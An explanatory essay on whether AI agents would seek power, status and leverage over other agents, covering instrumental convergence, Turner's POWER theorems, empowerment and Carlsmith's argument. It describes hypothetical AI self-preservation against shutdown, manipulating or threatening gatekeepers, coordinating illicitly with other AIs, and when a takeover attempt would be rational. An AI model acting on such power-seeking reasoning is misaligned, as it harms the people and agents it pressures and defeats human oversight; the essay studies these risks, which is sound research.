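# Why AI agents may seek power and social influence over other agents

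## Means, ends and power among several agents

An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company, or a program that books flights. Most agents share their world with other agents, and what one can achieve depends partly on what the rest do. Philosophers and computer scientists who study power-seeking ask whether this dependence gives an agent a reason to acquire power over the others, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

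A software agent has fixed a bug in a company's payment system, but company rules require a colleague, human or software, to approve the change before it goes live. The agent's task has nothing to do with colleagues, yet it cannot finish without this one. It can wait or write a clear explanation of the fix. It can also review the colleague's pending work in the hope of a favour in return, build a record of good fixes so that approvals come faster, persuade an administrator to give it the right to approve changes itself, or threaten to hold up the colleague's work until the approval arrives. Some of these moves would also help with later tasks that have different purposes. The question is whether an agent that wants to control what happens in a shared world will tend to seek status, influence or leverage over the other agents in it, even if it does not value these for their own sake.

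### Goals, and two senses of power

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps the agent get something else. Here "wants" means that the agent's choices reliably favour the thing, whether or not the agent has feelings. A rough test is whether the agent would still pursue the thing if it no longer led to anything else. If the company dropped its approval rule, the bug-fixing agent would stop seeking its colleague's approval, so that approval is an instrumental goal.

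The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Survival is the standard example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that people seem to value their own survival for itself, while an artificial agent might place no final value on survival and still protect itself, because it can do little for its goal once it no longer exists. He also noted that a member of an intelligent social species might well care about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about reputation, "not even to the slightest degree", and could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. If such a mind sought status, it would have to be because status helped it count.

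"Power" also has two meanings. *Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, and *power over* is the ability to determine what another agent does or can do. *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) matches these to two senses in the Oxford English Dictionary, an ability to do or effect something and the "possession of control or command over others". The match is slightly imperfect, since the dictionary's first sense also covers the ability "to act upon a person", but this overlap shows how the two are connected. Power over the reviewer is one way for the bug-fixing agent to get the power to release its fix, though the company could also scrap the rule. Power over somebody may also be of very little use, as when a guard has a great deal of power over a prisoner who can do nothing the guard needs.

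### Influence, status and leverage

Influence is a causal effect of one agent's actions on another agent's actions. If a pricing program at one online shop cuts the price of a kettle and a rival shop's program lowers its price in response, the first program has influenced the second, whether or not it was set up to take the rival into account. Nearly every agent has some influence in this sense, so it would be unsurprising to find that AI agents have it too. The claim worth debating is that they would choose actions in order to gain it.

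Status is a standing that makes others defer, though psychologists disagree on the definition. According to *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013), social psychologists tend to reserve "status" for respect and admiration, and use "power" for unequal control over resources. Evolutionary psychologists use "status" more broadly, for the deference, influence, attention and access to resources that an individual gets more or less unchallenged, whatever the reason. The broader usage suits software better, because a program can defer to another without admiring it.

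That deference can come from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, or from prestige, which others confer freely. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, drew this distinction and traced prestige to learning. In their account, natural selection favoured people who could identify their most successful neighbours and copy them. Copying is easier at close quarters, so learners also evolved a disposition to flatter and defer to their chosen models in exchange for access. Once many people did this, newcomers who could not yet judge anybody's skill could see whom others deferred to and start by copying them.

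Researchers had disagreed about whether dominance brings people influence in human groups. Some held that people gain influence only by seeming competent and generous, while others thought human hierarchies were rooted in intimidation. Cheng and her colleagues had groups of strangers complete a task together and then rate one another. People who used either dominance or prestige were more influential, as judged by group members and outside observers and on a behavioural measure. Group members liked the prestigious people but did not much like the dominant ones, despite their influence. In a second study, eye tracking showed that viewers of video clips looked longer at both kinds of people than at people low in both dominance and prestige. Groups of strangers doing a single task provide little evidence of how long a rank built on fear would last. Still, the distinction has remained useful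 to researchers. *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) cites accumulating evidence that dominance matters in people and is separate from prestige. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction to study social networks in rural Colombia.

AI agents could plausibly gain standing by either route. A program on a company's network has dominance if it can revoke the other programs' login credentials and they have learned to answer its requests first because slow programs lost their access. A debugging agent has prestige if its patches nearly always pass their tests and other agents have started sending it their hard cases and adopting its patches unchecked. The newcomer's shortcut carries over well enough, though without the flattery, since an agent with no time to test every peer can send its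 work to the one that everybody else already uses. A single agent can have both kinds of standing at once, just as a schoolteacher may frighten some pupils and be admired by others. In earlier work that Cheng and her colleagues cite, ratings of dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated.

Leverage is the ability to influence what another agent does by making what it gets depend on its behavior. A scheduling program that controls a queue for computing time could promise an earlier slot to agents that share their data, or threaten those that refuse with a later one. Leverage overlaps with dominance, but it lasts only as long as a particular bargain. An agent with status, by contrast, gets deference without making a new offer or threat each time.

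### The formal tools

Much of the formal work on these questions uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, for example that the fix is ready, the reviewer is busy, and two other changes are waiting. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in every state it might meet. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result is for its goal. The best policy is the one with the largest expected total reward.

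Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ, normally set between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward r that arrives n steps from now has a present value of γⁿr. The planning horizon is how far ahead an agent considers consequences. It is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 10 when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when γ is 0.99. Suppose the bug-fixing agent can release a partial fix on its own for an immediate reward of 1, or spend its time winning the reviewer's trust and receive a reward of 2 three steps from now. The delayed reward has a present value of 2γ³, which is about 1.46 when γ is 0.9, so the agent should work on winning the reviewer's trust. If γ is 0.7, the value falls to about 0.69 and the agent should release the partial fix. The two options are equal when γ is about 0.79.

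When there is a second agent, the reward from a policy also depends on the other agent's policy, so we can't say which policy is best until we specify what the other agent is doing. The usual solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent in it. For example, two agents might each decide whether to review the other's work, where reviewing lowers the reviewer's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. If both review, each gets 2. But whatever the other does, each gets 1 more by not reviewing, so the only equilibrium is that neither reviews and both get nothing. If the two interact repeatedly, each can make its next review depend on how the other behaved last time. This gives each agent leverage over the other, and mutual reviewing can then become an equilibrium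 too.

In a constant-sum game, the agents' payoffs add up to the same total however they play. Two agents dividing 100 hours of computing time are in such a game if only the hours they get matter to them, because an hour for one is an hour less for the other. The reviewing game is not constant-sum, because its payoffs add up to 4, 2 or 0 depending on what the agents do. The agents in that game can gain by cooperating.

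The last two tools come from information theory and measure how much one thing depends on another. Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose an agent sends a colleague one of four messages, each equally often. If the colleague reacts differently to each, the mutual information between message and reaction is two bits. If two of the four messages are urgent and the colleague only distinguishes urgent messages from the rest, it is one bit. If the colleague ignores the messages, it is zero.

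Mutual information depends on how the agent happens to behave. An agent that sends the same message every day has zero mutual information with its colleague's reactions, however attentive the colleague is. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. It is written C = max I(A; S), where A is the action, S is what follows, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions. Noise lowers capacity, so if a colleague misreads one yes-or-no request in ten at random, the channel's capacity is about 0.53 bits instead of one. Because capacity measures what an agent could bring about, whether or not it does, it is a natural candidate for a measure of "power to". In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its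 sensors later pick up.

### Where the idea came from

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early version, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro listed drives to self-improve, to have clear goals and choose rationally, to protect those goals from modification, to protect oneself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. For example, a robot meant only to play chess can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. He argued that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations,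 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His five examples were self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and noted that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal among modern humans even though nobody has a drive to do it.

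Neither list includes influence, status or leverage. Nor does the short definition on the EA Forum's page *Instrumental convergence thesis*, which gives self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition as the usual examples. Other agents do appear in both men's work, mostly as threats or complications. In a 2008 talk that Omohundro published in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*, they are adversaries who make money from an agent's inconsistent preferences, opponents it might deter by visibly committing itself to revenge, and bystanders it may hurt while acquiring more resources. Omohundro went further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), writing that if others have resources, systems will have a motive to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". That sentence comes close to a claim about power over others, but it doesn't explain when an agent would choose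 one of these methods over another. The same piece also has an example in which others have leverage over a system, which has become very poor and accepts payment to change its own goals to promote a marketer's products.

Bostrom's treatment, the best known, is more guarded and leaves open how the thesis applies among several agents. Other agents matter in his exceptions, where an agent might change its own goals so that potential partners can trust it to keep a bargain, or neglect its own knowledge because it can ask reliable experts. He also notes that people accumulate wealth largely to gain status, friends and influence. But much of his discussion of technology and resources concerns what he calls a singleton, a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals, for which status hardly matters. For agents that may have powerful rivals, he concedes that strategic considerations complicate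 the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend" and might seriously qualify his examples.

### The positions and the disputes

One position, the convergence thesis, is that influence over others is useful for most final goals, so agents with little else in common will seek it. The main tool for making this precise is Alexander Turner's formal measure POWER, the value an agent can expect from a state, averaged over many possible goals. A second position is that agents whose objective is control itself will seek status, because the deference of others extends what they control. A third is that, under competition, agents that gain influence will outlast or outgrow those that do not, whatever their original goals. Sceptics deny that having goals leads to power-seeking by default, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to examine whether the convergence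 thesis is true.

They disagree on four questions. Must one agent's gain in power come at another's expense? Do agents that seek influence get it by cooperating or by coercing others? Do language-model agents, programs that act by producing text and operating other software, actually seek influence as a means of completing the tasks people give them? And if designers reward an agent for increasing the power of others, does it stop seeking power over them?

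## The case that influence over others serves most goals

The convergence thesis starts from the fact that an agent can choose only among outcomes it can bring about. Whatever it prefers, it is more likely to get something it likes if it can bring about more outcomes. It can know this before it knows what it will prefer. For example, a student who hasn't chosen a career can be fairly sure that savings and good health will be useful, because they would help in nearly any career.

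Many outcomes depend on what other agents do. They own money, machines and information, they can refuse permission, and they can do work that the agent cannot do alone. An agent that wants to eradicate malaria needs regulators to approve a drug trial, factories to make the drug and villagers to take it. An agent that wants to sell cosmetics in the same region needs the cooperation of the same groups. If either agent can change what these people do, it can reach outcomes that it could not reach before, and for many goals one of the new outcomes will be better than any of the old ones. This reasoning holds even if the agent is unselfish and the others are not hostile, as long as they control something useful and the agent can affect their decisions without giving up too much.

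### Advanced planners

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this argument in detail for what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, chooses its actions by planning towards objectives, and has a model of the world good enough to predict how gaining power would affect those objectives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps out his premises, includes persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that bring power, alongside scientific research, engineering and strategy.

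Carlsmith argues that power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition, so a planner generally has an incentive to gain and keep it, and strategic awareness lets the planner notice this incentive. He counts social influence among the useful resources, along with money, computing power, energy and skilled labour, and expects a sophisticated enough planner to seek control over them if that would help it reach its objectives. Several of his examples of unwanted power-seeking directly involve other agents, such as a system that gets people to do things for it, makes them more reliant on it, or coordinates illicitly with other AI systems.

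He also points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps, but they learned to lock them away because the seekers could use them to get over the walls. So an agent can have a reason to control something just because another agent would benefit from it. Carlsmith is careful not to read too much into this, because the environment was very simple and it isn't clear that the agents were planning at all.

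Carlsmith treats the argument as an empirical claim about a wide variety of systems, which leaves room for exceptions. He describes a possible counterexample, an AI system that runs an electrical grid and plans cleverly to send power to only one of two towns but never considers plans that would gain it more control. Training might produce planners like this, because developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see. But he considers this delicate to rely on, since the planner would have to keep overlooking a means to its objective that it is able to recognise.

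### A door that another agent controls

A small example shows how much influence is worth. An agent can end up with one of four outcomes. It can reach two of them on its own, but another agent, the gatekeeper, controls access to the other two. The agent's goal assigns each outcome a reward, and we draw the four rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best.

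If the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected value of the best of n outcomes is n/(n + 1). The agent therefore expects 2/3 when the door is shut and it can choose between two outcomes, and 4/5 when the gatekeeper opens the door and it can choose among four. The gatekeeper's cooperation is worth the difference, 2/15 or about 0.13, to an agent that does not yet know its goal.

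Suppose that winning the gatekeeper over takes one step, during which the agent gets no reward, and that the agent must decide before it learns its goal whether to do so. Its expected reward is then γ × 4/5 with influence and 2/3 without. Influence gives the higher expected reward only if γ is greater than 5/6, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about six steps. An agent with a shorter horizon should instead take the better of the two open outcomes.

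Even a patient agent will often gain nothing by opening the door. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so for half of all goals the best one was available without opening it. If there are six outcomes behind the door instead of two, the expected best reward with the door open rises to 8/9, the threshold for γ falls to 3/4, and the best outcome was already available for only a quarter of goals. So the case for influence gets stronger as other agents control more of the outcomes that might matter.

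It also matters whether the agent knows its goal when it decides. An agent that knows its goal should approach the gatekeeper only if γ times the best reward behind the door exceeds the best reward in front of it. With two outcomes on each side, this holds for γ²/2 of all goals, or about 41% when γ is 0.9. With six behind the door, it holds for 3γ²/4 of them, or about 61%. With two outcomes behind the door and a γ of 0.9, an agent that doesn't know its goal should therefore always seek influence, while most agents that know theirs should not. The convergence thesis is thus stronger for general-purpose agents, which may have to prepare for tasks they haven't yet been given, and weaker for an agent with one fixed and easily satisfied purpose.

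### The formal measure of POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a measure that extends this sort of calculation to any finite environment. They define the POWER of a state s, for an agent with discount factor γ, as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, meaning the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the best policy. E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control which state it starts in. The fraction in front turns the total into a rate, so an agent that can get a reward of 1 in every future step has a POWER of 1, whatever its discount factor.

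If the outcomes in the door example are states that the agent can stay in forever, its POWER is 2/3 in front of a door that stays shut and 4/5 in front of an open one. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent must accept whatever reward that state has. One action is more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

Which state has the most POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only reward function in the distribution rewards being switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER. The paper therefore looks for results that hold across many distributions.

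Empowerment, the measure from information theory, gives the same ranking for the door. In a deterministic world it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so two outcomes give one bit and four give two bits. But it requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and it ignores how the agent discounts later rewards. Turner and colleagues also construct two environments with the same empowerment, only one of which lets the agent pursue an early reward and a later one independently. POWER is higher in that environment under most reward functions.

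All of this measures *power to*. The gatekeeper can raise or lower the agent's POWER by opening or closing the door, but the gatekeeper has no goals in the formula.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for Markov decision processes, in which the agent always knows the current state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and the agent's action. They also assumed that the number of states is finite and that the agent follows an optimal policy.

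The theorems need a symmetry in the environment. For each policy, we can record how much time the agent would spend in each state after starting from a given one, counting later steps for less. The records for all policies describe what the agent can do from that starting state. State A offers a copy of state B's options if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every record available from B into one available from A. Roughly, the agent can do everything from A that it could do from B, with some states swapped.

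"Most reward functions" has a technical meaning here. All the versions of a reward function that can be made by reshuffling which states get which rewards form a group. An option counts as better for most reward functions if, in every such group, at least as many versions strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. An equal split is therefore enough, and the count doesn't depend on which versions a designer is likely to choose.

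The proof is a counting argument. If a version of the reward function favours the smaller set of options, swapping that set's rewards with those of its copy inside the larger set gives a version that favours the larger set. No two versions become the same after the swap, so at least as many versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

It follows that if one state offers a copy of another's options, it has at least as much POWER as the other for most reward functions, at every discount factor. A similar result holds for which actions are optimal. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates it, if two actions lead into regions the agent will not otherwise reach, and the first region contains a copy of the second, then going to the first tends to be optimal. The copying condition is hard to satisfy at every discount factor, because the paths must match step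 by step.

The argument requires less symmetry when an agent cares only about its long-run average reward (γ = 1), because then only the places where it can settle matter, not the route it takes to them. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies for such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of these places, as long as the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. Being switched off is usually a single state with no exit, while staying on leaves many others available, so these agents tend to avoid being switched off. In the video game *Pac-Man*, where ghosts can kill the player, most reward functions make it better to avoid immediate death, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

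The door example shows when these results apply. When γ is 1, the delay doesn't reduce the reward, and the long-run theorem applies. With two outcomes on each side of the door, each side is best for equally many goals. With six behind it, going through the door is best for more goals. When γ is below 1, the extra step through the door means that path no longer exactly matches the path to an open outcome, so we have to calculate thresholds such as 5/6 ourselves.

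An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Because POWER is an average across goals, a large benefit for a few goals can raise it even if most goals favour the other action. For an agent that already knows its goal, moving to a state with high POWER may therefore be a detour.

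The most important gap is that the theorems do not cover what happens to other agents. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they concede that they do not formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER disempower others. If another agent always reacts in the same way to the same treatment, we can count it as part of the environment, and the theorems apply unchanged. If it has its own goals and adapts to what the first agent does, we need a measure of POWER for two agents. Philosophers have also disputed how far the theorems apply to real AI systems, and Turner has since expressed reservations.

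### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents rarely find optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument needs only a weaker property, called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can reliably redirect it from the first set to the second. More exactly, a single relabelling of outcomes must turn every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

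They illustrate this with three outcomes for Pac-Man: dying at once, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of the six, so an agent that maximises utility stays alive in the other four. An agent that minimises utility also stays alive in four of the six, because death has the lowest utility in only two.

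The same tendency holds for several less extreme procedures. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. A Boltzmann-rational agent is more likely to choose better outcomes but sometimes chooses worse ones. Some agents draw a few outcomes at random and take the best, and others pick at random from the top tenth. For all of these, Turner and Tadepalli prove that if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller, at least n/(n + 1) of the reshuffled utility functions favour the larger set or are neutral. The six outcomes behind the door contain three copies of the two in front of it, so n is 3 and the formula gives the three quarters that we found by counting.

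The results concern agents that choose between outcomes rather than between movements. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that sends random messages is unlikely to persuade the gatekeeper of anything. But if six of the eight outcomes lie behind the door, an agent that picks an outcome at random and then works out how to reach it will need the gatekeeper's help three times in four.

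The theorem depends on the satisficer having no preference for outcomes that are close at hand. Suppose a satisficer accepts any outcome with a reward of at least 0.5 but checks the open outcomes first. With two open outcomes, it finds an acceptable one three quarters of the time without speaking to the gatekeeper. If every outcome is good enough, reshuffling the rewards won't redirect it, so it isn't retargetable in the sense the theorem requires. Designers could build agents like this, but they would get worse results whenever the better outcomes were behind the door.

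Turner and Tadepalli also connect retargetability to skill. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the earlier learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the reward cannot make it go anywhere else. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earns more than the key in the first one. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and will therefore produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power. By the same reasoning, an agent that cannot persuade or bargain will not pursue outcomes that require the gatekeeper's help, whatever its goal, but it may start to as its social skills improve.

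### Longer horizons and central positions

In the door example, a longer horizon makes influence more worthwhile, and it may also affect which kinds of influence agents want. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, calculated POWER for a single agent in grid mazes, where the agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. He drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the door example.

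With a γ of 0.01, the agent gives almost no weight to anything beyond its next step. Its POWER is then about the same at every junction in the maze, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. With a γ of 0.99, being at a junction is no longer enough for high POWER, which is concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Two of the junctions Harris compares have the same number of exits, but one is at least 10 steps from the far corner and the other is within seven steps of every cell. A short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, while a far-sighted one has more at the second. Harris found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

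This finding is about how cells compare at a given horizon, since a longer horizon raises POWER in all of them. Harris suggests that if far-sighted agents with different goals all value the same few places, they might compete for them, though he acknowledges that experiments with one agent cannot settle this. His mazes contain no other agents to influence, but organisations have central positions too. An administrator who handles everybody's requests is useful to know for many purposes, so a far-sighted agent has more reason to build a relationship with that administrator than with a colleague who can help with only one task.

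Harris also hypothesizes that an agent might use its POWER in two steps. It would first move to a position useful for many goals, then give up its remaining options as it closes in on the one outcome it wants. On this account, the agent doesn't have to hold on to influence. It might gain the gatekeeper's trust, go through the door, and then have no further need for that trust.

### Ways to open the door

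An agent can get a gatekeeper to open a door without any agreement between them. If the gatekeeper opens it whenever enough parcels have piled up outside, the agent can send parcels. The agent only needs to predict accurately how the gatekeeper will react, and the gatekeeper may never notice that anyone is trying to affect it.

An agent can use leverage to get past a gatekeeper by making an offer or a threat. It might promise to share what it finds, or threaten to cut off a service the gatekeeper relies on. Giving up options can sometimes increase leverage. A reader of Harris's work gave the example of a buyer and a seller who would both settle for any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a used car. If the buyer gives up the option of paying more, by making a believable public commitment never to go above $5,000, the seller's best response is to accept $5,000. Harris replied that the value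 of such sacrifices depends heavily on the situation. Even so, the number of options an agent has can be a poor measure of its leverage.

An agent with status only has to ask the gatekeeper to open the door. The gatekeeper may comply because the agent has usually been right, or because it has punished refusals before. The main advantage of status is that it can serve for many tasks. Suppose the agent can complete one task per step, with new rewards each time and two outcomes on each side of the door. If it ignores the gatekeeper, it expects 2/3 per step. If it had to spend a step bargaining before every task, it would expect 4/5 every other step, an average of 0.4 per step, which is worse however patient it is. If it instead spends one step earning the gatekeeper's lasting deference, it loses the first task but expects 4/5 in every later step. This is worthwhile whenever γ is above 5/6.

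An agent would need a γ of more than about 0.98 for ten steps without reward to be worthwhile. But an agent can often build prestige with little extra effort, by doing its ordinary work where others can see how well it turns out. We should therefore expect agents that anticipate many tasks to value prestige more than agents that stop after one.

### Reasons to leave it shut

Opening the door brings a small benefit, which a fairly modest loss of reward can cancel. With two outcomes behind the door, one step of delay and a γ of 0.9, influence raises the expected reward from 0.67 to 0.72. An agent that does not yet know its goal should therefore give up no more than about 0.05 in reward for the gatekeeper's help. With six outcomes, it could give up to about 0.13.

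The attempt may also fail. With two outcomes, if failure costs only the lost step, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 5/9. If a failed attempt leads the gatekeeper to have the agent shut down, leaving it with nothing, the required chance is about 93%. So if others punish threats severely, agents should be far more willing to make polite requests than threats. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point about the extreme case of AI takeover, arguing that an attempt is rational only if the AI system sees a realistic chance of success. According to the essay, the system also needs a suitable capacity for planning, suitable motivations, and incentives that favour the attempt overall.

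Carlsmith answers the objection that most people are not very power-hungry by noting that people have roughly the same abilities as their peers, that laws and customs constrain them, and that many ways of gaining power would violate ethical rules they care about for their own sake. Hardly anyone should devote their life to founding a billion-dollar company, because the expected return is too low, but most people would, as he puts it, "walk across the street to pick up a billion dollar check". On his view, people's restraint depends partly on their circumstances, so an agent that could persuade others more easily, or with less fear of punishment, might show much less restraint.

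An agent's own goal can also rule out some ways of opening the door. The example rewards only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them. If an agent wants what is behind the door but also cares about not manipulating anyone to get it, manipulation may leave it worse off. It could still use honest requests and fair trades, so it would still have a reason to seek those kinds of influence.

Finally, gaining one agent's cooperation may mean losing another's. The gatekeeper may have a rival who stops cooperating with anyone who deals with the gatekeeper, in which case the agent swaps two outcomes for two others and still expects 2/3. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but argues that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the claim does not help predict what the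 agent will do. The claim becomes more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because with that much power it would no longer have to give up one agent's cooperation to get another's.

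## The case that maximising control produces a drive for status

In the convergence thesis, power is a means to other goals. Designers can also build an agent whose final goal is control itself. Such an agent would have a more direct reason to seek status than an agent that wants to eradicate malaria, because every agent that defers to it adds to what it controls.

### Control measured in bits

This argument rests on a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). Engineers usually write a new reward function for every task, and the three computer scientists wanted one that would suit any agent in any situation. They started from three rough indicators of how well placed an individual is: the sugar around a bacterium, the money in a person's bank account and a chimpanzee's social status. Each indicator applies to only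 one kind of creature, but a higher level of any of them comes with more options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar survives longer and can reach more places, a richer person can do more things, and a chimpanzee of higher status has more choice of mates and interacts more with others.

Klyubin and his colleagues measure an agent's control by counting only the differences it can make that it can also perceive. Counting the available actions would not work, because two actions can have the same result. Whether two results are the same also depends on what one looks at. A reader who turns a page with the left hand instead of the right sees the same text but feels a different hand move. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's control if the patient never perceives any effect.

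Empowerment is then

E = max I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of n actions starting now and S is what the agent's sensors read when the sequence is over. This is a channel capacity with the agent at both ends, so an agent next to a working light switch has more empowerment than one next to a broken switch, even if it never touches the switch. When nothing the agent does makes a difference it can perceive, E is zero. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to stay alive.

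Salge and his colleagues also propose the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which is that evolution has shaped living things to act "as if they were maximising their empowerment" whenever they have no particular goal. Natural selection gives too little feedback to prepare an animal for every situation it might meet, so a general preference for keeping options open would be useful. In the weak version, animals only act as if they maximised empowerment, perhaps by approximating it, while in the strong version they actually calculate it. Salge and his colleagues mention the strong version because an artificial agent could do the calculation, but they do not claim that animals do. They add that the research so far is not conclusive.

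The hypothesis covers only organisms without specific goals, which limits how far it applies to AI. A program assigned to fix a bug has a specific goal. To predict that it will seek control, we must assume either that the convergence thesis is true or that a designer has rewarded the program for control.

### From control to status

Jacob Cannell, a blogger on AI and neuroscience, applied the measure to status in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He starts from the difficulty of planning for distant goals. Human reproduction, for example, comes about 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms after birth, and Cannell finds it implausible that a brain could plan for it directly. He argues that evolution instead gave animals a nearer objective, empowerment, which helps with almost any distant goal. For the same reason, he expects some approximation of empowerment to be useful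 in building general-purpose AI.

His next premise is that, in a world with other agents, "much of an agent's ability to control the future flows through other agents". He concludes that a drive for social status and influence is a natural subgoal of empowerment. He explains human curiosity and much of what people find fun in the same way, with sexual attraction as the main exception.

The point about planning does not show that agents should have control as their final goal. If control is useful because it serves a distant goal, an agent can treat it as a means. Harris suggests that an agent first gains POWER and then gives up its options to get the outcome it wants. An agent that maximises empowerment never takes that second step. Salge and his colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will not seek out the state somebody wants it to reach if that state is not a highly empowered one. Cannell's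 argument therefore predicts a more persistent interest in status than the convergence thesis does, but it applies to fewer agents.

How much an agent's control depends on others varies by setting. A reliable machine adds as much to empowerment as an equally reliable person, so an agent that commands plenty of machines may have little use for others' deference. The bug-fixing agent is in a different position because company rules reserve a decision for its colleagues that no machine can make for them.

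There is also little experimental evidence that maximising control leads agents to seek status. Cannell lists many experiments in which agents that maximise some version of empowerment move to the middle of mazes, use keys, escape predators or learn to walk, but most of these test control over physical surroundings. For status and influence he cites only *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which rewarded agents directly for changing what other agents did. Because influence was part of their reward, these agents did not have to discover that it was useful for something else.

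The experiment does support the weaker claim that agents can learn to influence others when they are rewarded for it. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, since it encourages an agent to increase the mutual information between its actions and those of others. But the reward depends on influence the agent exercises. Empowerment also includes influence it could exercise but doesn't, so an agent that maximises empowerment might acquire a position of authority and then give no orders.

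A direct test would reward agents only for their own empowerment, place them among other agents and see whether they tried to gain deference. In simulations that Salge and colleagues review, agents evolved for their own empowerment gathered in structured groups, partly because the others gave their sensors something to detect. Jaques and colleagues mention an earlier video-game opponent designed to maximise, among other things, the effect of its actions on the player's future state. It tended to stay near the player. Neither result comes close to showing that the agents sought status.

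### What a follower adds

An agent that can reach four states with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. Suppose it gains a follower, to whom it can give a yes-or-no command without giving up anything it could do before. The follower carries out the command with probability p and otherwise does the opposite. If the agent can observe what the follower does, the follower adds

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

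H(p) is the uncertainty about the command that remains after seeing what the follower did. A follower who obeys 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so adds about 0.53 bits. This brings the agent's total to 2.53 bits, the same as if it could reach nearly six states on its own. A perfectly obedient follower adds a full bit, equivalent to doubling the number of states the agent can reach from four to eight.

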